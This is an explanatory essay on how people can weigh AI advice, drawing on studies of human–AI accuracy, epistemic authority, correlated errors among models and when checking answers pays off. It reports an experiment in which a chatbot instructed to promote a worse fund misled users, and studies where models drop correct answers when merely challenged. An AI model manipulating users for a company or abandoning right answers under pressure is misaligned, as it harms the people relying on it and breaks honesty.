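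Giving a strong AI's answer low weight reduces accuracy. Suppose the overlap is 0.5 and the person is again right 76% of the time alone. If she gives the AI's answer full weight, combining it with her own evidence is more accurate than using the AI alone until the AI is right about 82% of the time. If she gives it half weight, this threshold falls to about 80%. Above 80%, a person who gives half weight would do better to copy the AI's answers, even though she may still have evidence it lacks, because she loses more accuracy by weighing the evidence badly than she gains from her own evidence.

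A person who weighed everything correctly would never do worse with the AI's answer than without it, since she could ignore it. Amin and colleagues therefore treat the effect of advice as the marginal value of the AI's information minus a *behavioural penalty*, the accuracy people lose by using that information badly. Advice does harm when the penalty is larger than the marginal value.

They also conclude that, if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, AI alone will eventually outperform people who use AI. This follows if an AI can acquire all the relevant evidence. But if a person has evidence that no AI can get, such as a symptom only she has felt, AI alone may never outperform the two together.

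### What experiments have found

Earlier experiments had shown that people with AI often do worse than AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared each combination of people and AI with either the people or the AI, whichever did better alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

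This is a demanding comparison. An increase in a doctor's accuracy from 60% to 80% with an AI's help still counts as a loss if the AI alone would have reached 85%. The result therefore doesn't show that AI made people perform worse than they did alone.

Combining people with AI produced gains when the people were better than the AI and losses when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues also found losses when the task was to make a decision, and significantly better results when it was to create content. Underweighting a strong AI would produce the losses with a better AI, as in Kong and colleagues' model. The gains with a weaker AI suggest that overlap was not usually high, because a weak AI with high overlap should have done harm. Most of these experiments were done before chatbots were widely used, so their average result is weak evidence of how people perform with today's models.

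Kong and colleagues tested their model on newer data from ChatBench, which Chang, Anderson and Hofman published in 2025. In that study, 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Kong and colleagues used the cases where a worker answered alone, talked to the AI, received a definite recommendation and then answered again. That left 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

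The workers' accuracy rose from 61% alone to 82% with AI. How this compared with the accuracy of AI alone depended on the model.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers | 1,160 | 1,039 |
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Worker with AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Worker's final answer right, AI wrong | 51 | 74 |
| Worker's final answer wrong, AI right | 89 | 66 |

Workers using GPT-4o were less accurate than GPT-4o alone. They avoided 51 of its errors but gave a wrong answer 89 times when it was right. With Llama, the two numbers were close enough that the difference could be chance. Workers responded to the two models similarly and were about as likely to accept a correct recommendation from either, so the difference in results came mostly from how often each model was right.

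Kong and colleagues estimated that workers gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the rational weight (0.285, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.32). At that weight, an answer that is 95% likely to be right influences them about as much as one that is 70% likely to be right should.

To measure how this affected accuracy, the researchers simulated a rule for cases in which the worker's first answer and the AI's recommendation differed. The rule chose whichever was more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question over up to 50 attempts. It followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements, while the workers had done so in 70%. This raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points to 87.7%, close to GPT-4o's own. For Llama, the rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Unlike the workers, it could not read Llama's explanation and judge whether it made sense.

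The rational weight is a harsh standard for these workers because they saw one conversation and couldn't know how the AI had done on the same question in 50 attempts. Some of their apparent underreliance may therefore be reasonable caution. The estimate also depends on how the researchers treated questions that the AI always got right or always got wrong, which made up 62% of the cases. Other reasonable choices gave weights from 0.22 to 0.37, still far below 1.

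Overlap was harder to measure. Kong and colleagues estimated it at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama by comparing which questions were difficult for people and for the AI. It was about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. An estimate based on the workers' behaviour was much higher, at 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama, and reversed the order of the two models. The researchers prefer the lower estimates because they are more direct. If those are right, neglecting overlap would have done these workers little harm, and giving the AI too little weight was the larger problem.

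Both models date from 2024. Exam questions also give people little chance to add their own evidence, because the question contains every detail specific to the case, whereas a patient asking about his own symptoms has more to add.

### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person should weigh an expert's judgement against their own reasons. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, argues that they should not. Joseph Raz's theory of practical authority concerns whose instructions people should follow, and she adapts it to belief. If someone is an authority for me, the fact that they believe something "replaces my other reasons" rather than adding to them, which philosophers call *preemption*. I am justified in treating someone as an authority if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing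 what they believe than by working it out myself.

The main argument for preemption concerns track records. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time on two-option questions, a layperson is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 questions, they will disagree on about 34, and the expert will be right on 27 of those. A layperson who trusts her own answer in some of the 34 cases will lose more correct answers than she gains, unless she can tell which seven the expert got wrong.

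Critics reply that preemption requires people to discard too many of their own reasons. Jäger (*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, 2015) finds the view especially problematic when the person and the authority already agree, because the person would have to give up reasons that led to the same conclusion. He prefers a "Socratic" authority, who helps people understand the subject better by showing them how their own reasons fit into the case for and against a claim. Lackey (*To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, 2016) argues against both always adding an authority's reasons to one's own and always replacing one's own with the authority's, and concludes that people should never believe preemptively.

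Another difficulty is that an authority can say something absurd. On Zagzebski's account in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), as reviewed in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, the reason to believe an authority does not depend on what the authority believes. In a much-discussed example, a trusted doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. A patient who weighs reasons can easily refuse, because his evidence against taking that many pills is far stronger than his evidence that the doctor is reliable. Defenders of preemption answer that he should stop treating the doctor as an authority on this point. Both approaches let him refuse, but the second also requires him to use his own knowledge.

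*Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI**, applies the dispute to AI and sides with the critics. People may assume that a system with an excellent record has already considered their own reasons when it hasn't. He proposes that a person should follow a demonstrably reliable AI unless one of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the field in which the AI has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or makes recurring errors.
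- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The person has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Lange describes the AI's answer as one reason among others, but this rule is closer to all-or-nothing, because the person follows the AI whenever none of the conditions holds. He also thinks few current systems would easily qualify, though some medical imaging systems come close.

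Others object to calling an AI an authority. *Experts or Authorities? (2024)* argues that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions are. That may be right about the word, but the log-odds rule requires only that the AI's answers are a reliable sign of the truth.

Kong and colleagues' model can show when each side is right. If τ<sub>H</sub> is the person's capability and τ<sub>A</sub> is the AI's, the best weights on their log-odds are

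*w*<sub>H</sub> = (τ<sub>H</sub> − λτ<sub>A</sub>) / (τ<sub>H</sub> − λ²τ<sub>A</sub>) for the person, and

*w*<sub>A</sub> = τ<sub>H</sub>(1 − λ) / (τ<sub>H</sub> − λ²τ<sub>A</sub>) for the AI.

Suppose the person has four cues and the AI has eight, all equally informative. The AI is twice as capable as the person in every row of this table, and only the number of shared cues changes.

| Cues they share | Overlap | Weight on the person's view | Weight on the AI's view |
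|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the bottom row, the AI already has all of the person's evidence, so she should give her own view no weight and adopt the AI's, as Zagzebski recommends. In every other row, her view deserves some weight, as the critics hold. In the top row, it deserves full weight, even though the AI is much more likely to be right than she is.

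An expert's greater reliability is therefore not enough to justify replacing one's own judgment with the expert's. The track-record argument compares following the expert with following oneself, but leaves out the option of using both. In the example above, weighing would rarely change which answer the layperson chose, since 90% outweighs 70%, but it would change how sure she should be. The chance that the expert was right would be 79% if they disagreed and 95% if they agreed. Under preemption, she would put it at 90% in both cases and miss a useful sign of which answers to check.

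The same calculation limits Jäger's objection about agreement. A person's own reasons should raise her confidence from 90% to 95% only if the expert did not already have them. If the expert did, her confidence should stay at 90%, and keeping her own reasons would not make her more accurate.

Most of the reasons that the man on warfarin has himself probably belong in the bottom row. He may think ibuprofen must be mild because shops sell it without a prescription, but a chatbot has that fact too, along with much evidence about bleeding. But if he had a stomach ulcer last year and hasn't mentioned it, he has evidence the chatbot lacks, though he may not know how much it should change the answer. In such cases, Lange suggests giving the AI the new reason and asking again, so that the better-informed adviser does the weighing.

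Giving an AI a fact does not guarantee that it will use the fact well. The woman with the red toe had mentioned her diabetes, but both AIs still explained how to remove a splinter. Kong and colleagues assume in their model that both sides read all their cues correctly. When an answer seems to ignore an important fact, the person should give their own view of that fact as much weight as before, even though the AI was also given it.

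The model also measures only accuracy, while Jäger cares about understanding and Lange worries that experts who always defer will lose their skills. A trainee doctor who copies a better AI may make fewer errors this year but be less able to notice the AI's mistakes later. She can reduce that risk by reaching her own diagnosis first, even when she expects to defer to the AI entirely.

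## Deciding between sources that conflict

People often have little evidence of their own and have to choose between sources that contradict each other, such as two chatbots, a chatbot and a doctor, or a chatbot and a printed page.

Before choosing between sources, it helps to check whether they are answering the same question from the same facts. The 70-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat could get opposite advice from two chatbots that both reason correctly, because one might use the 2001 stroke score and the other its 2024 replacement, or because she may have told only one of them about her mini-stroke. She can check by giving both the same facts and asking each which score it used. If they still disagree, she has to decide which one to believe.

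### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, studies a modern version of the problem. A novice hears two supposed experts contradict each other and knows too little about the subject to rely on his own opinion. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence he can still use:

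- the arguments that each expert gives
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the two by other experts, including formal qualifications
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman was writing about people, and some of this evidence is much weaker when one of the sources is a fluent AI.

A novice can seldom assess an expert's argument directly, because many of its steps are *esoteric*, meaning only specialists can tell whether they are true. But the novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, which suggests that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign of expertise, since a skilled debater can give them without knowing much.

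This warning applies even more to chatbots. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, the chatbot gave more facts than the human advisers and justified its recommendations more often, and participants found it more rational and convincing. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models. Those whose written answers kept most closely to the question tended to be less correct. The rank correlation was −0.46, though 15 models are too few to measure it precisely. A chatbot can also produce a rebuttal to almost any objection, so its ability to keep answering is little evidence that it is right. Laypeople can still check an argument's *exoteric* statements, which take no expertise to verify, such as the claim that a cited law exists.

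A benchmark score is the nearest thing an AI has to a qualification. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 90.5% of Manrique and colleagues' multiple-choice questions correctly, but its written answers averaged only 0.45 out of 1 for correctness. The models tested ranked in nearly the same order on both measures. A benchmark can therefore help a user choose between two AIs, but it may greatly overstate how often either is right. AIs are also biased judges of each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models because it marks their wrong answers as correct when it makes the same mistakes.

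Interests matter as much with AI as with people, but they are harder to see. Goldman cites a 1999 review by Friedberg and colleagues of research on new cancer drugs. In that review, 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A chatbot has no money at stake, but the company that runs it may. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When a chatbot was instructed to promote the worse fund, the share of people who chose correctly fell from 64% to 34%. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no difference.

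Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about which expert to trust. A novice can compile one because some claims that only experts can assess at first can later be checked by anyone. In 2001, only an expert could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. This method suits AI well, since a user can ask a chatbot far more test questions than any doctor would answer.

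But the answers may have been in the AI's training data. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models to forecast events that had already happened, and flagged 27% of the questions because their answers were probably in the training data. A fair test therefore needs answers that became known after the model's training ended or that never appeared online.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) doubts that laypeople reliably form better justified beliefs by assessing the experts. Goldman is cautious too, and notes that a juror can't collect the track records of rival witnesses. This doubt applies most to someone who meets two unfamiliar sources once, and less to someone who has logged a chatbot's answers for months.

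### When two AIs disagree

When two AIs disagree, asking a third and siding with the majority can fail. Goldman illustrates why with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion.

After an AI answers, the general rule is to multiply the odds that a claim is true by the probability of that answer if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If a second AI agrees, the odds are multiplied again by a similar ratio, but both probabilities now have to take the first AI's answer as given. If the second AI is as likely to repeat the first one's answer when it is wrong as when it is right, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

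Most pairs of AIs are only partly independent. Suppose two AIs are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and the second agrees with the first 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. If they agree, the odds that their answer is right increase by a factor of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, from 4 to 1 to 6 to 1, which is a probability of 86%. If the two AIs were independent, the probability would be 94%.

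When two equally accurate AIs disagree on a yes-or-no question, each is equally likely to be right. If one is more accurate, it is more likely to be right, and its advantage grows with the number of errors they share. Suppose one AI gets 10 questions in 100 wrong and the other gets 20 wrong. If their errors are independent, the better AI is right in 69% of their disagreements. If they share eight errors, it is right in 86%, because shared errors cause no disagreement and the weaker AI made most of the remaining errors. A user who knows which AI has the better record on this kind of question should therefore usually follow it.

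Kim and colleagues measured how often models share errors. In one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. Some of the excess may come from wrong options that would seem plausible to anyone. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

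### How many sources several AIs are worth

A formula from survey statistics turns shared errors into an *effective number of sources*. Suppose *n* estimates have the same error variance, σ², and the errors of every pair have a correlation of *r*. The error variance of their average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *k* independent estimates would have an error variance of σ²/*k*. Setting the two equal gives

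*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

In Spiro's study, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model's error was its stated probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The average correlation between two models' errors, *r*, was 0.77, so the three models count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent sources.

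| Correlation between errors | Three sources count as | Nine sources count as | Most that any number can count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters, but the comparison is rough. Two forecasters who put every event at 50% would have perfectly correlated errors under this definition, because they would make the same error on each event. Some of the 0.77 correlation therefore reflects events that were hard to predict rather than mistakes the models shared. The models are also old, and the human forecasters on Metaculus were more accurate than all three.

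The row for 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. If the models had erred independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were right in 91% of cases, so unanimity was good evidence but far from proof. People disagreed about many of the sentences, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

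When several equally reliable AIs give the same answer, a user can roughly estimate how likely it is to be right by multiplying one AI's log-odds of being right by the effective number of independent AIs. For three AIs that are each right 80% of the time, the estimate is 98% if they are independent and 84% if their correlation is 0.77.

Voting can do worse than asking one good model. On Manrique and colleagues' 305 multiple-choice questions, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote can't show which one. Still, the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would help a user who didn't know which model was best. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, 21 AI judges counted as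 only about 2.6 independent sources, yet the panel outperformed each individual judge.

Choosing AIs from different companies gives limited protection against shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested pairs of open-weight models, in one analysis by reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, because it also depends on how often each model is wrong. A more accurate second AI may therefore be more useful than one that is just from a different company.

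Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. They present a claim and its opposite to a model separately, and a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. A user can try this on two AIs that agree, although an AI that is consistently wrong will pass.

### How people respond to several AIs

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) studied how 348 people in online experiments used advice from one, three or five simulated AIs. Each participant judged 50 cases of one kind: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. Participants answered, saw the AIs' predictions with short explanations, and answered again. Every AI was right in exactly 70% of the cases, and participants' first answers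 were right in about 64%.

People's final answers were correct more often with advice from three AIs than from one on the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task (68% against 64%), but not clearly so on the reoffending task. Advice from five AIs was not measurably better than advice from one on any task. The table shows how often people in the five-AI groups switched to the majority's answer when it differed from their own.

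| Task | All five agreed | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

A single dissenting AI made people more willing to keep their own answer, and this effect was significant on the reoffending and dating tasks. Three-to-two splits among the AIs lowered people's confidence on the income and reoffending tasks, and people's final answers were not measurably more accurate than their first ones on any task.

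Dissent among the AIs made people rely less on the majority's advice but no better at telling whether it was right. In the income task with three AIs, people whose first answer was right kept it 21% of the time when the AIs were unanimously wrong and 60% of the time when one dissented from the wrong majority. People whose first answer was wrong switched to the right one 90% of the time when the AIs were unanimously right, but only 46% of the time when one dissented from the right majority.

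Giving unanimous advice more weight is reasonable, and in this experiment unanimous panels were usually right. The simulated AIs were simple statistical models trained on the same 500 cases, so the figures may not apply to chatbots. Giving the AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone had no measurable effect on accuracy or reliance.

### When an AI disagrees with a human expert

A human expert is usually a better check on an AI than another AI is, because people and AIs tend to make different mistakes. Kong and colleagues found little overlap between the exam questions that online workers found difficult and those that two chatbots found difficult. But an expert who has asked the same chatbot may be repeating its answer, so it helps to ask whether the expert reached a view before consulting an AI.

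The two sources may also have different facts. A doctor may have felt the patient's abdomen, while the chatbot may have found a guideline that the doctor hasn't read. The patient has good reason to prefer the doctor's answer when it depends on the examination. If the answer depends on the guideline, the patient or the doctor can look it up.

If the conflict remains, the patient can tell the doctor the reason the chatbot gave for its answer. Goldman points out that when a second expert agrees with a first, the agreement carries extra weight if the second has examined the first's reasons and could have rejected them. By the same logic, a doctor who considers the chatbot's reason and explains why it doesn't apply gives the patient more evidence than one who just repeats the diagnosis. Taking the doctor's view back to the chatbot is less useful, because the chatbot may change its answer merely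 because it was challenged.

Conflicting advice can lower people's confidence in a decision even when they reject the advice. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, reports an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School, published that August. The 440 participants talked briefly with another person, decided how much money to give them, and predicted how much that person had given in return. The researchers then showed participants an estimate labelled as coming from an AI, set above or below their prediction, and let them revise their answer.

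Participants were less confident after seeing the estimate, and those who rejected it lost more confidence than those who accepted it. This may be reasonable, because under the log-odds rule opposing evidence should lower a person's confidence even when it is too weak to change their answer. But the study had no group without advice, so answering a second time may have lowered confidence by itself.

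The participants whose confidence matched their accuracy used the advice more selectively. Of these, 48% moved towards the estimate when they were unsure of their prediction, compared with 14% when they were confident. The difference was smaller among participants whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Handling a conflict well therefore depends partly on knowing how reliable one's own judgement is.

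### When an AI disagrees with a document

Some documents settle a question because they set the rule being asked about. If a shop's returns policy allows 30 days and a chatbot's answer is 14, the chatbot is wrong about the policy. A medicine leaflet or an encyclopaedia only reports facts, so it can be mistaken or out of date.

When an AI working from memory contradicts a specific legal text, the text is the more reliable source. The models Manrique and colleagues tested had no internet access, and only about half of the laws and rulings they cited in a sample of written answers were correct. The rest were the wrong ones or didn't exist. Only one of the 15 models correctly answered a question about a 2024 ruling by Colombia's Constitutional Court, probably because the ruling appeared after their training data ended. A chatbot that searches the web may do better, and the user can open the page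 it cites and compare it with the legal text.

Documents contain errors too. After several rounds of expert review, one answer option in the Colombian benchmark still contained the figure "thirty percent (10%)". The reader should check that a document is current, covers their situation, and contains a specific claim rather than a general warning.

### A chatbot against a pharmacist's leaflet

Suppose the man on warfarin has decided against ibuprofen and is taking paracetamol for his back. A chatbot tells him that paracetamol is safe with warfarin and needs no special precautions. But according to a leaflet from his pharmacist, taking paracetamol regularly for more than a few days can strengthen warfarin's effect, and he should arrange an extra blood test.

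The chatbot's answer and the leaflet may not conflict, because the answer may have been based on occasional paracetamol use. He starts a new conversation and asks whether someone on warfarin who takes the full dose of paracetamol every day for three weeks needs an extra blood test. The answer is no. The leaflet is from this year and covers his situation, so the two sources do conflict. He asks two more chatbots, and both give the same answer as the first.

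He then considers the argument all three chatbots give, that paracetamol doesn't thin the blood. Even a layperson can see that this doesn't address the leaflet's warning, which is that paracetamol makes warfarin stronger. He also considers that leaflet publishers may warn too much to avoid blame, but that would explain a vague "ask your doctor" better than a warning with a specific effect and a specific test.

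Finally, he compares track records. Suppose, using invented figures, his log shows that each chatbot is right on 85% of such questions, and that leaflets are right on 97% of specific drug interactions. If the starting odds are even and the leaflet's errors are independent of the chatbots', the odds are 32 to 1 for the leaflet and 5.7 to 1 for a single chatbot. The result depends heavily on how he counts the other two chatbots.

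| How he counts the chatbots | Chance that the leaflet is right |
|---|---|
| As one source | 85% |
| As 1.2 sources (*r* = 0.77) | 81% |
| As three independent sources | 15% |

He would reject the leaflet if he treated the chatbots as independent, but he should believe it if their errors are as closely correlated as those of Spiro's forecasting models. A blood test is also a small inconvenience compared with the risk of a serious bleed. He phones the pharmacist to arrange one, and mentions the chatbots' reason so that she can respond to it.

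## Deciding what to check and when to withhold judgement

The man on warfarin arranged a blood test because a test was little trouble compared with a serious bleed. People can decide which AI answers to check in the same way, by comparing the trouble of checking with the loss it is likely to prevent.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making if

chance of error × chance that the check catches it × loss avoided > cost of the check

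Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot which station her train leaves from, and going to the wrong one would delay her by 100 minutes. The chatbot gets 5% of such questions wrong, and checking the train company's website would catch 80% of those errors. Checking therefore saves her an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 minutes, so it is worthwhile if it takes less time than that.

A check usually avoids only part of the loss, because an error still has to be corrected once it's found. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a formal version of the rule in which a person who finds an error has to redo the task, which takes time and may fail. If the traveller needs 10 minutes to work out the right station and succeeds 90% of the time, she avoids a loss of 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 minutes, so the check is worth at most 3.2 minutes.

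Huang and colleagues also assume that longer checks bring diminishing returns. Suppose the first minute of checking exposes 60% of errors, the second exposes 60% of those that remain, and so on. If there is a 5% chance of an error that would waste 100 minutes, the first minute of checking saves 3 minutes on average, the second saves 1.2 and the third saves about 0.5. The third minute saves less time than it takes, so checking should stop after two.

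Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on who bears the loss from an error. In the same model, an employee can reasonably skip a check that the employer would want, because the employee spends the time but the employer bears most of the loss.

Someone with limited time has to choose which claims to check. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) measures the gain from a check as the error rate of the original answer minus the error rate of the check. If all checks take the same time, it is best to start with the one that has the largest gain, which may not be the one for the claim most likely to be wrong. If a chatbot gets 30% of claims about an obscure battle wrong, and the only website about the battle is wrong just as often, checking the website gains nothing. If the chatbot gets 10% of dates in a famous war wrong and an encyclopaedia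 gets 2% wrong, using the encyclopaedia's dates leaves eight fewer errors per hundred dates.

The timing of checks also matters when an AI agent carries out a task in many steps. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), when a check reveals an error, the user must find and correct the first wrong step, and the agent then redoes everything after it. Frequent checks waste time on correct steps, but infrequent checks make each error slower to trace and repair. The study's algorithm chooses checkpoints that minimise the user's total expected time.

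### Checks that overturn right answers

A check can also lead someone to drop an answer that was right. If *p* is the chance of error, *d* the chance of catching it, *L* the loss avoided and *c* the cost of the check, the rule becomes

*pdL* − (1 − *p*)*fM* > *c*

where *f* is the chance that the check overturns a right answer and *M* is the loss when it does. Suppose the website would mislead the traveller in 2% of the cases where the chatbot was right, again at a cost of 100 minutes. This takes away 0.95 × 0.02 × 100, or 1.9 minutes, and leaves the check worth only 2.1. If it misled her more than 4.2% of the time, it would do more harm than good even if it took no time. Small rates of false alarm matter because right answers outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1.

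Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" can be a harmful way to check its answer. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. They then challenged every answer separately with "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!"

| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": right answers dropped | "Are you sure?": wrong answers fixed | "You are wrong!": right answers dropped | "You are wrong!": wrong answers fixed |
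|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

A mild question halved GPT-5.2's accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy held steady until the user contradicted it. Newer models may behave differently, but a user can't know in advance which kind of challenge will make a particular model less accurate.

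For short factual answers, *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenges without new information made right answers wrong but did not correct wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that challenges could raise or lower accuracy overall, depending on how long a reply the model could write before committing to a final answer. A challenge puts more right answers at risk when the model is more accurate. If a model is right 90% of the time, challenging it raises accuracy only if it corrects wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it abandons right ones. A change of answer under challenge is therefore weak evidence, and the user should look for a new reason they can check elsewhere.

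### Ranking checks by independence

A check is more likely to catch an error if whatever caused the error doesn't also affect the check. The table lists kinds of checks from least to most independent.

| Check | What it shares with the AI's answer | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading the explanation | The same model and the same attempt | Contradictions, slips in arithmetic, steps that don't follow |
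| Asking the same model again | The same training | Errors that vary between attempts |
| Opening the cited source | The AI's choice of source | Invented sources and misreadings |
| Searching elsewhere | Sometimes the same original source | Unreliable or unusual sources |
| Redoing the work | The question and its assumptions | Most other errors, if the person has the skill |

Rereading an AI's answer takes little effort, and people do notice some faults this way. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in think-aloud sessions, inconsistencies within an explanation were among the features that affected how much people relied on the AI. But a consistent explanation can still be based on a false claim.

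Asking a model the same question again adds little if it repeats its mistakes, and Ding found that GPT-4.1 often did this on science questions. Asking another model helps only if it is different enough from the first. Kim and colleagues compared two closely related Llama models and found that when both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

A chatbot's citation counts as evidence only once someone has opened it. Several of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed took sources as a sign that the chatbot had done research, though several had also found links that were fake or inaccessible. One said she probably wouldn't check a source if she was in a rush. Of the 1,000 people in their survey, only 14 said they always checked a chatbot's answers, and 39 said they never did.

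The reader needs to find the passage that supports the claim, because a real page on the right subject may not support it. In the test of Google's AI summaries, more than half of the correct answers linked to pages that did not confirm them. A page that does support the claim may still be unreliable, and the AI may have left out better pages that contradict the claim.

Redoing the work is the most independent check, but it is usually the slowest, and someone who lacks the skill may replace a right answer with a wrong one. It often makes sense to start with a quick check and continue only if the remaining risk justifies it. If the traveller's first check never raises false alarms and finds nothing wrong, the chance of error falls from 5% to about 1%. A second check that catches 80% of the remaining errors is then worth less than a minute of the traveller's time, and even less if it tends to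 miss the same errors as the first.

### Lateral reading

*Lateral reading* means leaving a page to find out what others say about it. *ReadProbe* (2023) traces the idea to Wineburg and McGrew, who watched students, historians and professional fact-checkers judge information online. The students and historians tended to stay on the page and read it through. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to search for other sources, and they reached more accurate judgements in less time.

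Searching for information about a source beyond its own page works because whoever makes a page controls its design, tone and description of itself. Suppose a chatbot recommends a supplement for joint pain and cites a clinic's website. A user who reads the page closely finds a doctor's name, a list of references and a clear explanation. But a search for the clinic's name might show within a minute that it sells the supplement, and a search for the supplement might turn up a trial in which it didn't work.

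A chatbot's answer can look convincing when read on its own, so the user should check it against other sources. They can take one claim from the answer, leave the conversation and search for the claim in neutral words. They should skip any AI summary at the top of the results, which may share the chatbot's errors. They also need to check whether the pages they find have separate evidence, because ten sites that copy one press release count as one source.

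### When explanations help and when they only persuade

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets the person verify the answer. In their example, if an AI reports only that a maze has a way out, the person has to trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. This check can show that the route is wrong, but not that the maze has no way out.

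Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer, people with AI did better than either people or AI alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence were enough without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already public, which could have biased their judgements.

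The effort of checking also affects how much people rely on AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) found in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard to do alone. Overreliance rose when explanations were harder to understand and fell when people could earn a bonus for doing well. They conclude that overreliance is partly a strategic choice, in which people accept some wrong answers because checking seems to take more effort than it is worth.

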